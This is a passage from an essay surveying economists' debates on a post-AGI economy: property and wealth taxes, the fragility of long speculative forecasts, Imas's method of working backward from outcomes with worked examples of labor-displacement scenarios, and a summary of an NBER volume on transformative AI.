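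Zvi also sees a conflict between unlimited respect for property and calling for heavy taxes on wealth. The conflict is weaker if parliaments pass the taxes and courts apply them to everyone, since owners can pay them and still have secure title to the rest of their property. But the taxes would then work only if the state had power over the richest owners, which is one of the disputed premises.

Some of the conclusions would still hold if the premises about ownership were false. Wages could still become a tiny part of income, whoever owned the machines. But if AIs owned most of the capital, the claim that the heirs of today's richest investors would own nearly everything would be false, although those heirs might still own most of what people still owned.

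### Long chains of speculation

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy and whom Zvi quotes, thinks people lose sight of how fragile predictions about a world with superhuman AI are. They need many assumptions, any of which could change the result. He compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of finding a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. He values such predictions for suggesting possibilities, but rarely finds them a good enough reason to act decisively now. His caution also applies to Kulveit and Zvi, because a confident prediction that AIs will end up owning everything needs many assumptions too.

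Policy advice is especially vulnerable if standard models stop applying. Daniel Eth, another writer Zvi quotes, says he has no idea whether taxing wealth or consumption would be better after AGI, because the textbook case for taxing consumption depends on assumptions that may no longer hold.

Albrecht draws the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty, telling Trammell and Patel's critics that he has no good intuition about life across galaxies in a thousand years, so building from the basics seems reasonable to him. Zvi replies that he does not expect the basics to hold, and doubts that "wealth" and "consumption" would mean anything like what they mean now.

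Both have a point, because economists use "the basics" for two kinds of claims. The first kind holds whether a person or an AI makes the decisions, such as the fact that electricity used to run a data center cannot also heat a house. The second kind comes only from data on economies that needed workers, such as the finding that labor receives about 60 percent of income. Albrecht's warning that a capital tax lowers wages is of the second kind, so it is a better guide to the next few decades than to a galactic economy.

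### Starting from the outcome

In the interview with Patel, Imas proposes working backward from possible outcomes. An economist would assume, for example, that the labor share falls to zero and ask what must have happened to produce that, then do the same for a labor share that never changes. Comparing the two lists of conditions would show which data to collect.

Imas prefers this to individual forecasts because economists have been bad at making them. Around 1820 the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would destroy the jobs of his time and cause unrest. He was right about the jobs, but people spent the money they saved on other things, which created new work. According to Imas, the employment rate of prime-age Americans in 2026 is the highest since 2000. For forecasts, he would rather rely on prediction markets, which combine many people's views.

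Imas tried the method on a widely read scenario by Citrini, in which AI puts so many office workers out of work that the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, and workers earn $60 and spend it all. If AI shifts $20 of their income to the owners of capital, workers spend $40. The owners now have $60 and must spend or invest all of it to keep total sales at $100. If they spend or invest only $50, sales fall to $90. So the economy shrinks only if the owners have bought everything they want and don't invest the rest in things like data centers. He thinks this is very unlikely, although rapid automation could leave many people unemployed for a while.

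Imas, Patel and Trammell also discuss the "messy middle", a scenario from the writer Molly Kinder in which AI displaces many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Suppose a programmer earns $100,000 and AI can do her work for $95,000. Replacing her saves only $5,000, far less than her lost pay. If the AI costs $10,000, the saving is $90,000, enough to cover most of her lost pay. Trammell therefore thinks the scenario requires AI that is only slightly cheaper than people, which he considers a narrow window.

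Imas takes a milder version more seriously, because something like it happened to American telephone operators, whose work was automated between about 1920 and 1940. Many of them ended up in worse-paid jobs. He thinks such a slow decline may be politically worse than a sudden one, because governments respond quickly to emergencies, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Working backward from an outcome shows what it requires but not how likely it is. Estimating its likelihood takes data, and Imas complains that the main American database of the tasks in each job is outdated and of poor quality. Economists could also apply the method to politics, for example by starting from a future in which company shares pay nothing and asking how that came about. This would be close to the broad reasoning that Kulveit recommends.

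### The state of the field

Few economists work on these questions full time. Kulveit wishes that more than five or ten worked on them seriously. That number seems low, since at least 28 people wrote the sixteen papers in the National Bureau of Economic Research volume from the Stanford conference. But the organizers had asked them to "suspend disbelief", so the contributors do not necessarily expect transformative AI.

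Agrawal and colleagues, who edited the volume, divide it into five parts:

| Part | Subject | One of the papers |
|---|---|---|
| I | Growth, research and measurement | Ben Jones finds that experiments, regulation and slow adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited AI |
| II | Markets and firms | Athey and Morton show that countries that import AI could lose jobs and also pay monopoly prices |
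| III | Work and well-being | Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million Americans in jobs highly exposed to AI who would find it hard to adapt |
| IV | Knowledge and information | Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet warn that if AI passes on information too well, fewer people will bother to produce it |
| V | Policy | Chad Jones estimates that spending about 16 percent of GDP a year on preventing AI catastrophes could be worthwhile |

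Several papers question the assumptions that Kulveit accuses economists of overlooking. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat AIs as market participants and stress that nobody can be sure what goals they pursue. Shahidi and colleagues study what happens to companies when transaction costs are close to zero. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig challenge Hayek's argument for prices by arguing that AI could collect knowledge once held only by local people, which might make central planning more efficient than markets.

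Outside the volume, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses research on unstable and manipulated preferences to reexamine a classic theorem about markets. The theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

Agrawal and colleagues describe no paper in the volume about whether courts would keep protecting human owners, the premise that Zvi finds hardest to believe. The question would fit within the field, since the nine challenges in the research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues include decision-making power and safety risks.

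Growiec, who proposed dividing inputs into hardware and software, largely agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing. He wrote that publishing papers on transformative AI is a nightmare because reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and editors avoid risk. A small change to an established model is much easier to publish, but he thinks the result will probably be irrelevant or misleading. The editors of the NBER volume avoided part of this problem by giving contributors the unfamiliar premise at the start, so nobody had to persuade a reviewer to accept it.
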